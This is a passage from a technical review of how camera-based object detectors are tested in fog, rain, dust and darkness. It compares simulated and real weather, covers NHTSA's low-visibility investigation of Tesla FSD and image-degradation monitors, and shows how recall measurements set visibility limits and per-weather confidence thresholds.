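
The filters did best on fog, which mostly requires lowering the contrast. They did badly on night and snow, which change the lighting and surfaces of the whole scene.

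For testing a detector, the reasons for rejection matter more than the acceptance rates. The jury gave fake-looking weather as the reason for 97.5 percent of its imgaug rejections. Qwen had only about 25 rejections, and in two thirds of them the only complaint was that the scene had changed. Unlike fake-looking fog, such changes can make the original labels wrong.

A score close to that of real photographs also doesn't prove that the edits are indistinguishable from them. The jury saw the real images alone, not beside a clear version, and its members applied different standards. Gemini accepted 99 percent of the real images but only 44 percent of the edited ones, while Claude accepted 76 percent of the edited ones. Ruck and colleagues also used neural networks to convert the images to embeddings and measured how far the edited ones were from real images of the same condition. The generative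 editors again came closer than the filters, but in the embeddings from one network, CLIP, OpenAI's editor came out ahead of Qwen. The researchers didn't have people rate the images or run a detector on them.

Ruck and colleagues also suggest that the editors may score well because they add heavier weather than most real photographs show. The jury accepted only 93 percent of the real rain images, perhaps because light rain is hard to see. An edited image can therefore be easier to recognize as rain than a real photograph, without matching any particular rainfall.

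### Real dust in a chamber

Physical chambers use real particles instead of simulated ones, and instruments measure how dense the fog or dust is. Researchers at INRAE, France's national institute for agricultural research, and their colleagues built a chamber to find out how dust affects the cameras of farm robots. It spreads the dust as evenly as possible so that the researchers can repeat each test.

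The dust's optical depth, τ, is the product βd in the fog equation. By the Beer–Lambert law, which underlies that equation, dust with an optical depth of 1.5 transmits 22 percent of the light.

To check the law, the researchers sent laser beams through the dust between four pairs of instruments, three with equal gaps and one with a longer gap. If the dust is evenly spread and the law holds, all four pairs should give the same β. For optical depths up to 1.5, most of the differences in β were below 10 percent.

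The law did not work for the rectangular light panel used to measure contrast. Dust can scatter light from one part of a broad panel into the camera's view of another, and the law does not account for this extra light, so it gave a biased β. Image contrast still fell clearly as optical depth rose, mainly because of airlight. Dust also settled on the camera's window and reduced contrast further. In a long test, dirt on the window could make the air seem dustier than it is unless testers clean the glass or measure the deposit.

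A YOLO detector became less reliable as optical depth increased. The researchers identified a critical level beyond which a robot should no longer rely on its camera, and they propose using this level to trigger alerts.

A threshold in optical depth is convenient because it applies to dust of any density. But optical depth doesn't reflect the smaller size of distant objects in the image, so a threshold measured at short range may be too high at long range.

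### Measured fog and rain in a test hall

For *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (2025), Fadl, Schön and colleagues recorded fog and rain in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They placed a ball, a car and a pedestrian dummy at ten distances from the cameras, from 5 to 50 metres. They filled the hall with fog until visibility was about 8 metres, then recorded for about ten minutes while visibility rose to 100 metres. For rain, they used five intensities from 20 to 100 millimetres per hour.

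The fog drifted as it touched the cold floor and walls, which made the visibility readings fluctuate. The team therefore recommends using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds. They ran YOLO11x and DETR, both trained on COCO, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The table gives confidence scores for the pedestrian dummy, and a dash means the detector did not find it.

| Condition | Distance | YOLO11x | DETR |
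|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 m | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 40 m | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Rain, 80 mm/h | 50 m | – | 0.83 |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 40 m | – | 0.87 |
| Fog, 100 m visibility | 20 m | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The last row is surprising because both detectors found the dummy with high confidence at 10 metres in fog with 10-metre visibility, where it should have only 5 percent of its original contrast. The detectors may need very little contrast when a person is close and fills much of the image, or the fog in front of the dummy may have been thinner than the fog at the meter, which measures visibility at one spot. Measuring the dummy's contrast in the images would help settle this.

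YOLO11x detected the dummy with slightly lower confidence at 20 metres in fog with 100-metre visibility than at 10 metres in fog with 30-metre visibility. By the fog equation, more of the dummy's light reached the camera in the first case (55 percent) than in the second (37 percent), so confidence was probably lower because the dummy looked smaller at 20 metres.

Fadl and colleagues suggest that DETR copes better with heavy rain at long range because it relates all parts of the image to one another. That may be true, but YOLO11x only just cleared the threshold at 40 metres in 80 mm/h of rain, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of its misses. The scores also don't measure recall, because 20 nearly identical images of one dummy amount to little more than one trial.

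The recordings could still be used to test a fog filter directly. A tester could add simulated fog to the dry images of the dummy, using its known distance and a visibility of 30 metres, then compare the detector's output on those images with its output on images recorded in real fog at the same visibility. The hall has no wind or dust, so even a close match would not show how well the filter represents outdoor conditions.

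### When artificial rain counts as rain

Rain machines do not reliably produce the rainfall they are set to. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European test sites. At an outdoor rain field run by CARISSMA, which also runs the Ingolstadt hall, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At the PAVIN platform in France, a setting of 17 mm/h produced 19 mm/h, and a setting of 175 mm/h produced 139 mm/h.

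A chamber can also produce the right amount of water but with drops of the wrong size or speed. If the drops are half as wide, the same water makes eight times as many, each with a quarter of the cross-section, so their total area in the light's path doubles. Slower drops also stay in the air longer, so more of them are between a sensor and its target at any moment. In one earlier chamber test, lidar returns from a target fell as the rain setting rose but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, which the researchers attributed to a change of nozzles.

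Xia and colleagues assess artificial rain by its drops, by the natural rainfall it represents, and by its effect on a sensor. They measured drops at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, with the rain system set to "drizzle". At each point, a laser instrument sorted the drops by size and speed into a 32-by-32 grid. The team compared this grid with an average for natural rain of similar intensity, drawn from more than 10,000 one-minute samples collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. The more closely the drops resemble natural ones, the higher the resulting realism score.

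They then calculated the rainfall that each straight path through the area represents:

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its realism score, so points with unnatural drops count less. The uncertainty starts from the variation in rainfall along the path and grows if the drops are unrealistic or the sensor's response falls outside the range found in natural rain.

The team aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the number and strength of the returns with recordings made with the same type of lidar and dummy in natural rain. Path VI lies between paths IV and V, and its rain values are interpolated from theirs.

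| Path | Equivalent rainfall, mm/h | Drop realism | Lidar response compared with natural rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many returns |
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | Near or below the lower limit |
| III | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | Near or below the lower limit |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Too many returns |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close |

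A single setting therefore produced the equivalent of anywhere from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h of rain within the width of one lane. Path V had by far the most natural drops, but the lidar still received more returns from the dummy there than it would in natural rain of that intensity. Path V matched natural rain only partly, though, because rainfall varied more along it than along any other path.

Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI. Ordinary measures of how evenly the rain falls lead to the same two paths, so here the longer method explains the choice better but does not change it. The lidar results are also used in estimating the uncertainty, so the team acknowledges that they can't serve as independent proof that the method works.

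The method could use camera contrast or a detector's confidence instead of lidar returns, but the experiment included neither. Its natural-rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, which is the lightest rain in the Ingolstadt recordings.

### A Dutch junction at night

In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared a detector's response to real and simulated scenes in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in a game engine, reproduced its street lights, the vehicles' headlights and the reflections on the wet road, and placed vehicles at random in the lanes. For each of four conditions, they had 60 labelled frames of real video and 1,000 simulated frames.

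The table shows results for YOLOv8l, the larger of the two detectors. Recall is calculated from the published share of missed vehicles, and average precision (AP) uses an IoU cut-off of 0.25.

| Condition | Recall, real | Recall, simulated | AP, real | AP, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
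| Night, rain | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The simulation by Fokkinga and colleagues greatly exaggerated the effect of darkness, although they thought it looked realistic. From day to night, recall fell by a relative 5 percent in the real video and 21 percent in the simulation. The real night frames contain only 201 vehicles, but the 95 percent interval for their recall is roughly 0.72 to 0.84, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

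The results for the rainy night appear to match much more closely, with a relative drop of 21 percent in the real video and 16 percent in the simulation. Most of the loss in the real video appeared only when it was both dark and raining, whereas in the simulation darkness alone caused the loss and rain added nothing. A tester who compared only a dry day with a rainy night would have missed this difference and approved the simulation.

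The team also used existing virtual copies of five KITTI drives, which show how labelling can itself create a gap between real and simulated results. For a crowded street, human annotators had labelled 2,898 vehicles in the real video, while the software had labelled 5,327 in the copy, including hidden cars that a person could hardly see. YOLOv8l's recall was 0.88 on the real video and 0.68 on the copy, with no bad weather in either. Some of its false alarms on the real video were cars that the annotators had left out. Testers therefore need to apply the same labelling rule to both sets before attributing a difference to the quality of the simulation.

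A model can also score similarly on the real video and the copy while making different errors. On another drive, YOLOv8l had an average precision of 0.50 on both versions, but it raised 1,099 false alarms on the real video and 524 on the copy.

### Real weather as a reference

Real footage is also an imperfect standard of comparison. For *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues, also at TNO, filmed grassy dunes from a height of 30 metres between March and December 2023 to test the detection of people, vehicles and animals only a few pixels across. They compared a standard YOLOv8, which processes one frame at a time, with a version that processes three frames taken a second apart and can use movement to help detect objects. Neither model had been trained on severe weather.

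| Footage | Average object size, pixels | mAP, one frame | mAP, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12.0 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Wind | 15.2 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rain | 19.2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Haze | 19.3 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Both detectors did better in haze than in clear weather, probably because the objects in the haze footage were larger and 39 percent of those in the clear footage were filmed in other places.

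Comparing objects of similar size does not solve the problem. The one-frame detector scored lower in haze than in clear weather on objects under 10 pixels (0.42 against 0.65), as expected, but higher in haze on objects between 20 and 30 pixels (0.83 against 0.47). Differences between the scenes evidently affect the scores too much for these figures to show the effect of haze. The rain figures also come from only 79 frames containing 235 objects. The AegisBench check on real night photographs had a similar weakness.

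A nearby weather station recorded rainfall, wind and temperature, but the study gives no visibility readings for the haze, so a tester could not simulate the haze at the same strength. Venkatachalam and colleagues note that real-weather datasets typically lack visibility labels, which was one of their reasons for simulating fog.

van Lier and colleagues also trained both detectors on simulated haze. On real haze, this raised the one-frame detector's mAP from 0.59 to 0.64 but left the three-frame detector almost unchanged, at 0.80 instead of 0.81. In driving scenes, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* found that detectors trained only on simulated fog did not convincingly outperform clear-trained ones on real fog. Even where such training helps, it doesn't show that the simulation lowers recall by the right amount. Simulated haze that is twice too thick might still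 teach a detector to recognise faint outlines.

### Ranking models

A simulation can misestimate how much performance detectors lose and still rank them correctly. In the Eindhoven tests, YOLOv8l had a higher average precision than the smaller YOLOv8n in all four conditions, both real and simulated. That was an easy test because the larger model in a family usually does better, and closely matched detectors are harder to rank. If two detectors have real recalls of 0.57 and 0.59, a simulation that gives them 0.60 and 0.58 is accurate to within 0.03 but ranks them in the wrong order.

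In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared many segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They tested the models on street scenes altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on images of real bad weather from ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real scores, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly.

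| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow predicted the real results best, although it looks different from real snow to people, so a simulation need not look realistic to be useful. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did, possibly in part because the fog in ImageNet-C does not vary with distance. The brightness corruption matched night poorly, which is unsurprising because it makes images lighter.

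The high average correlation calls for some caution because better models tend to do better in all conditions. Scores on clear images might therefore predict the real results nearly as well. The relevant test is how much adding the simulated scores improves the prediction from clear images alone.

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) asked whether simulations can be used to choose the right system for visual mapping and tracking. They tested systems that work out a moving camera's path from its video, not object detectors, and their main measure was the error in that path in metres.

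The choice of simulation reversed the ranking of two systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons that used filters treating the image as flat, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 that used effects accounting for depth or scene physics. The team also combined rain, fog and brightness effects with a change in contrast, and compared the results with real drives.

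| Simulated condition | Real condition | Better system in simulation | Better system on real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog and contrast | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Brightness and contrast | Cloudy evening | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The rain and fog simulations led to the same choice of system as the real drives, while the simple light simulation led to the wrong one. Thomas and colleagues point out that a uniform change in brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, uneven lighting, sensor noise and automatic exposure.

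Two matches out of three is weak evidence that the rain and fog simulations are reliable. With only two systems, random guessing would have a 50% chance of picking the real winner at least twice in three attempts. The real drives also followed different routes from the simulated ones, and the ranking changed between routes even in clear footage. The reversal between flat filters and depth-based effects is better supported because it is based on 76 comparisons, although all of them use the same route.

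A simulation is most useful for ranking detectors when it predicts that bad weather will change their order. In the TNO dune footage, the three-frame detector was ahead in clear weather, wind, rain and haze, so a clear-weather test would have been enough to choose it. AegisBench predicts that detectors will rank differently in smoke than in firelit haze. Labelled drone footage of real wildfires could test this prediction.

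## Crashes in poor visibility and systems that monitor their own view

Cars with camera-based driver assistance already drive through real fog, dust and glare on public roads. The main public record of how they perform in these conditions is an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision and uses only cameras to sense the road.

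### The investigation of Tesla's system

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. NHTSA learned of the crashes through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

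On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extends the case to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and names six more recent incidents for analysis. The notice lists two injury incidents but only one injury, which may be why some news reports mention two injury crashes and others one injury.

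The allegation has narrowed since November 2024, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 notice focuses on FSD's degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA alleges that the system failed to detect the degraded view or to warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any alert came only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

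NHTSA's investigation counts only conditions that the car's own equipment cannot deal with. It leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle.

### Tesla's position and its update

Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. That requirement works only if drivers know when to intervene, and NHTSA suspects that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that FSD's view had deteriorated. It also offers no protection in a car without a driver. In May 2025, NHTSA cited the investigation when it asked how Tesla planned to evaluate its robotaxis.

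Tesla introduced the degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation at the time: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023.

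According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated software. When it closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

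Outsiders can't check Tesla's analysis. Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing its answers would cause substantial competitive harm. A later set of answers has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's confidentiality requests show that NHTSA looked at incidents beyond the nine crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

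On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where known. It also asked how long FSD takes to detect a degraded view, alert the driver and disengage. A graded fog test produces similar measurements.

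NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's public claims match what FSD can do, such as Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Another question is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not describe the document's conclusions, and the title alone is weak evidence.

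Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, software changes and the radar document.

### What the crashes cannot show

To calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, NHTSA would need to know how far FSD had driven in glare, fog and dust. Both information requests cover mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even complete answers might not supply that distance. The number of vehicles, 3.2 million, is no substitute because some owners may rarely use FSD or rarely drive in fog.

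Crash investigators also have no clear-air version of the same drive for comparison. A car that lost track of another vehicle in dust might have lost it on a clear day too, perhaps because of the other vehicle's shape or position. A simulator can remove the dust and repeat the approach, but investigators have to infer what would have happened from the car's logs and video.

The crash count is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. Owner complaints do not add to the count, since NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for the engineering analysis.

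The nine crashes are also a selected sample, so they can't show how often FSD's warnings work. If FSD warned a driver about fog in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. A collection of missed stop signs can't show a detector's recall for the same reason.

A crash can result from a failure in any part of the system. The detector may have missed the vehicle ahead, or the tracking software may have lost it after it was detected. The software may also have braked too late, or the driver may have ignored a warning. NHTSA's phrase "lost track of or never detected" covers the first two failures, which require different fixes. The crashes are good evidence that poor visibility can cause a deployed system and its warnings to fail together, but they do not measure a detector's recall in fog.

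### Why confidence scores are a weak warning

A useful warning has to respond to the fog before the system detects the hazard. By the stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign tests, a car travelling at 100 km/h on dry asphalt needs 81 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, less than 1 percent of the light from a stopped car 81 metres away reaches the camera, so a warning triggered by detecting the car will come too late.

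A detector's confidence scores often fall in bad weather, but they are an unreliable basis for a warning because the detector scores only the objects it reports. Suppose it finds three cars in clear air, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Fog then hides the two farther cars and lowers the nearest car's score from 0.9 to 0.85. The average score rises from 0.70 to 0.85. If the last car disappears as well, there are no scores to average, and the output is the same as it would be on an empty road.

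A monitor needs to assess visibility from the image itself rather than from the number of objects detected. A quiet country road has few objects in any weather, so a low count does not necessarily mean that visibility is poor.

### Learning what a degraded view looks like

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, which a team at Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB institute first published in February 2026, describes such a monitor. It uses a detector's internal features, the grids of numbers the detector computes from an image before drawing any boxes. A small additional network combines features from several layers into an embedding that should reflect the image's condition but not its contents.

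To train this network, the team chooses a random sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by noise and compression, and applies it to two different clear photographs from COCO, perhaps of a kitchen and a street. Training pulls the embeddings of the two degraded images together and pushes them away from those of images degraded with other sequences. Since the kitchen and the street have little in common except the damage, the network learns to represent the damage.

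For two matching images with embeddings a and b, the training loss is essentially

loss = −log [exp(cos(a, b) / T) / Σ exp(cos(a, k) / T)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. T is a constant, and k runs over b and all the non-matching embeddings in the batch. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to the others. The program also crops the centre of each degraded image and enlarges it, which removes detail but keeps much of the content. Learning to separate these crops from the originals makes the network more sensitive to small losses of quality.

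The result is what the team calls a degradation manifold, an arrangement of embeddings in which images with similar damage lie close together. The program also keeps a running average of the embeddings of clear images. This average, μ, is the reference point for a normal view. For a new image with embedding z, the degradation score is

S = 1 − z · μ

Both z and μ have length 1, so the score S is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. To set the threshold for a warning, the operator chooses an acceptable rate of false warnings on clear images. If that rate is 5 percent, the threshold is the score that only 5 percent of clear images exceed. The threshold then stays fixed, although a new camera may require a new one.

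The monitor runs beside the detector and leaves its boxes unchanged. It adds 0.67 milliseconds per image, or about 4 percent of total processing time. When the team instead retrained a detector's own layers for monitoring alone, detection became much worse. The two tasks conflict because a detector should give the same answer despite blur or noise, while a monitor should react to them.

### Results by severity and corruption

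The team measures each monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent. The table shows results on COCO photographs with a mixture of simulated corruptions. The last two columns give the share of degraded images that each monitor misses when it raises false warnings on 5 percent of clear images.

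| Monitor | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 3 | AUROC, severity 5 | Missed, severity 1 | Missed, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 | 90% | 53% |
| Activation histograms (YOLOv10) | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 89% | 40% |
| Degradation manifold (YOLOv10) | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 | 26% | 9% |

Confidence scores are barely better than guessing at the mildest severity and still miss half the images at the strongest. They come from RetinaNet, an older detector, so comparing them with the manifold is not entirely fair. Activation histograms, which summarise the detector's internal features without learning about degradations, also do much worse than the manifold, even though both use the same detector.

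Much of the manifold's advantage comes simply from training on degraded images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same features and degradations to label images as clear or degraded reached an AUROC of 85.4 at severity 1 and 90.2 at severity 5. Arranging the embeddings by type of degradation therefore adds about 3 points at severity 1 and 7 at severity 5.

An average over corruptions hides large differences here too.

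| Simulated corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fog | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Snow | 82.9 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Spatter on the lens | 55.0 | 60.6 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Darkening | 48.9 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 98.1 |

The monitor detects even the lightest simulated fog, although its standard training includes no weather. It barely detects light spatter, and it detects darkening only at the highest level. These misses are harmless if the object detector still works well on those images. Across 24 corruptions, including darkening, each at five levels, those the monitor detected more easily tended to reduce mAP more, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

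The team presents the score as a warning that the view is abnormal, not as a prediction that the detector will fail, because the score does not measure how much recall the detector has lost. For defocus blur and several kinds of noise, the average distance from the clear reference tends to shrink as severity increases, even though the monitor still separates these images from clear ones almost perfectly. The monitor would also probably not give a warning when a parked van hides a child, because nothing is wrong with the image.

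Real weather is harder to recognise. The team compared photographs taken in clear and bad weather, using the standard monitor and a version also trained on simulated weather.

| Real condition and image collection | AUROC, standard | AUROC, with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, Seeing Through Fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Dense fog, DSERT-RoLL | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| Heavy snow, Seeing Through Fog | 68.9 | 71.9 |
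| Light snow, DSERT-RoLL | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| Light rain, DSERT-RoLL | 60.3 | 77.6 |

Scores were at least 98.7 at every level of simulated fog, but 77.4 and 91.0 for real dense fog in the two collections. Training on simulated weather helped in every case, even though the simulated fog in these tests does not account for distance. The clear and foggy photographs show different scenes, so differences in location or lighting could make the monitor look better or worse than it is. None of the tests include airborne dust or low sun, two of the three conditions in the Tesla investigation.

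### What false warnings cost

A false-warning rate of 5 percent is high for a camera that runs continuously. At 30 images per second, it amounts to 5,400 false warnings in an hour of clear driving. Neighbouring frames look alike, so many of these would come in bursts. The system could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before alerting the driver, but this would delay some genuine warnings. The Fraunhofer monitor judges each frame separately, and the team has not tested it on video.

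Poor visibility is also rare in most places, which makes a warning less informative. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are badly degraded. At its detection rate for severity 5, the monitor would flag 91 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 clear images. About five in six warnings would be false, and drivers might learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce false warnings, but the monitor would miss more mild fog.

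The harm from a false alarm depends on what the warning triggers. Washing a clean lens wastes a little water, while braking for no reason on a motorway may cause a collision from behind. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports, however, that NHTSA ended a separate investigation on 2 July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard. The investigation covered unexpected braking in general, so its closure does not show that frequent false alarms about fog would be safe.

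On the same day, NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more misses. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false warnings less annoying, but drivers may also overlook correct ones. To judge this tradeoff, NHTSA requested the thresholds and the counts of correct warnings, false warnings and misses for two versions of Tesla's monitor. It also requested the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training and test data.

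## How test results shape operating limits, retraining and reporting

A team whose detector misses too many pedestrians in fog can keep the vehicle out of thick fog, lower the confidence threshold or retrain the model. All three options are based on the same recall measurements, but each needs further evidence before anyone can rely on it.

### From a recall curve to a visibility limit

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system should work, usually including road types, speeds, light and weather. To set the fog limit, a team measures recall at several visibilities, decides what recall the task requires, and finds the visibility at which recall falls to that level.

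Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle requires a recall of 0.85 and tests a detector on 400 pedestrians at each of four simulated visibilities. All the figures are invented.

| Visibility | Measured recall | Less a margin for sampling error | Less a further 0.04 for the sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 200 m | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 150 m | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
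| 100 m | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

A straight line between the measured values at 150 and 100 metres reaches 0.85 at 135 metres. But another 400 pedestrians would give slightly different results, so the third column uses a lower limit that the true recall should exceed with about 95 percent confidence:

lower limit = R − 1.645 √(R(1 − R) / n)

Here R is the measured recall and n is the number of pedestrians. This moves the visibility limit to about 150 metres. The margin should be wider if the same people appear in neighbouring video frames.

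The last column allows for the difference between simulated and real fog. In the operator's real footage at a visibility of 200 metres, the detector found 88 of 100 pedestrians, a recall 0.04 below the simulated result. If the same shortfall applies at every visibility, the limit rises to about 190 metres.

A hundred pedestrians are too few to measure the gap precisely. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, and if the gap were 0.11, the detector would fail even at 300 metres. More simulated images would shrink only the first margin, so more real footage would help the operator more, especially footage from near the proposed limit.

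The shuttle also has to estimate visibility while driving. If its estimate can be up to 20 percent too high, it should stop at a reading of about 230 metres to be sure of stopping before the true visibility falls below 190 metres.

A limit can also depend on speed. A car that needs 81 metres to stop from 100 km/h on dry asphalt needs 27 metres from 50 km/h. In fog with 100-metre visibility, 9 percent of the light from a pedestrian 81 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 44 percent at 27 metres, and the nearer pedestrian looks three times as tall. The operator could therefore measure recall at each speed's stopping distance and set a separate visibility limit for each speed. An average first failure coefficient could not replace these measurements, since about half the images fail at coefficients below the average.

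### A threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the confidence threshold in fog recovers objects that the detector has found but scored too low. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tests a way to choose a separate threshold for each kind of weather without changing the detector, YOLOv8x. It applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses errors on labelled calibration images to bound the expected error on new images.

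For each calibration image, they calculate the share of true objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ. R(τ) is the average of these shares over n images from one kind of weather, and α is the largest acceptable average. The chosen threshold is the highest τ for which

[n / (n + 1)] R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. It makes the rule stricter when there are few calibration images. With α at 20 percent, the average miss rate can be at most 19.4 percent with 128 images and 11.1 percent with nine. With four images, the detector must miss nothing. The bound holds for any number of images that can satisfy the rule, not only for very large collections.

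Taylor and colleagues tried this on two collections of real driving images. DAWN contains traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K includes many night scenes.

| Images | Threshold | Average share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Set on clear days | 28–36% | – |
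| BDD100K, night | Separate | Within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

In DAWN's fog images, a separate threshold raised the average share of objects found from 75 to about 81 percent. At night it raised the share from 64–72 percent to about 80 percent, but it also produced dozens of false alarms in every image, too many for a car to brake for each one. Presumably many objects at night score little higher than patches of background, so a threshold low enough to keep those objects also lets in many of the patches.

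The bound applies to the miss rate averaged over images, so it can hold even when recall across all pedestrians is low. Suppose a detector finds the only pedestrian in each of nine images but misses 10 of the 20 pedestrians in a tenth. Its miss rate averages 5 percent per image, yet its recall is 19 out of 29, or 0.66. The bound also doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on any single image.

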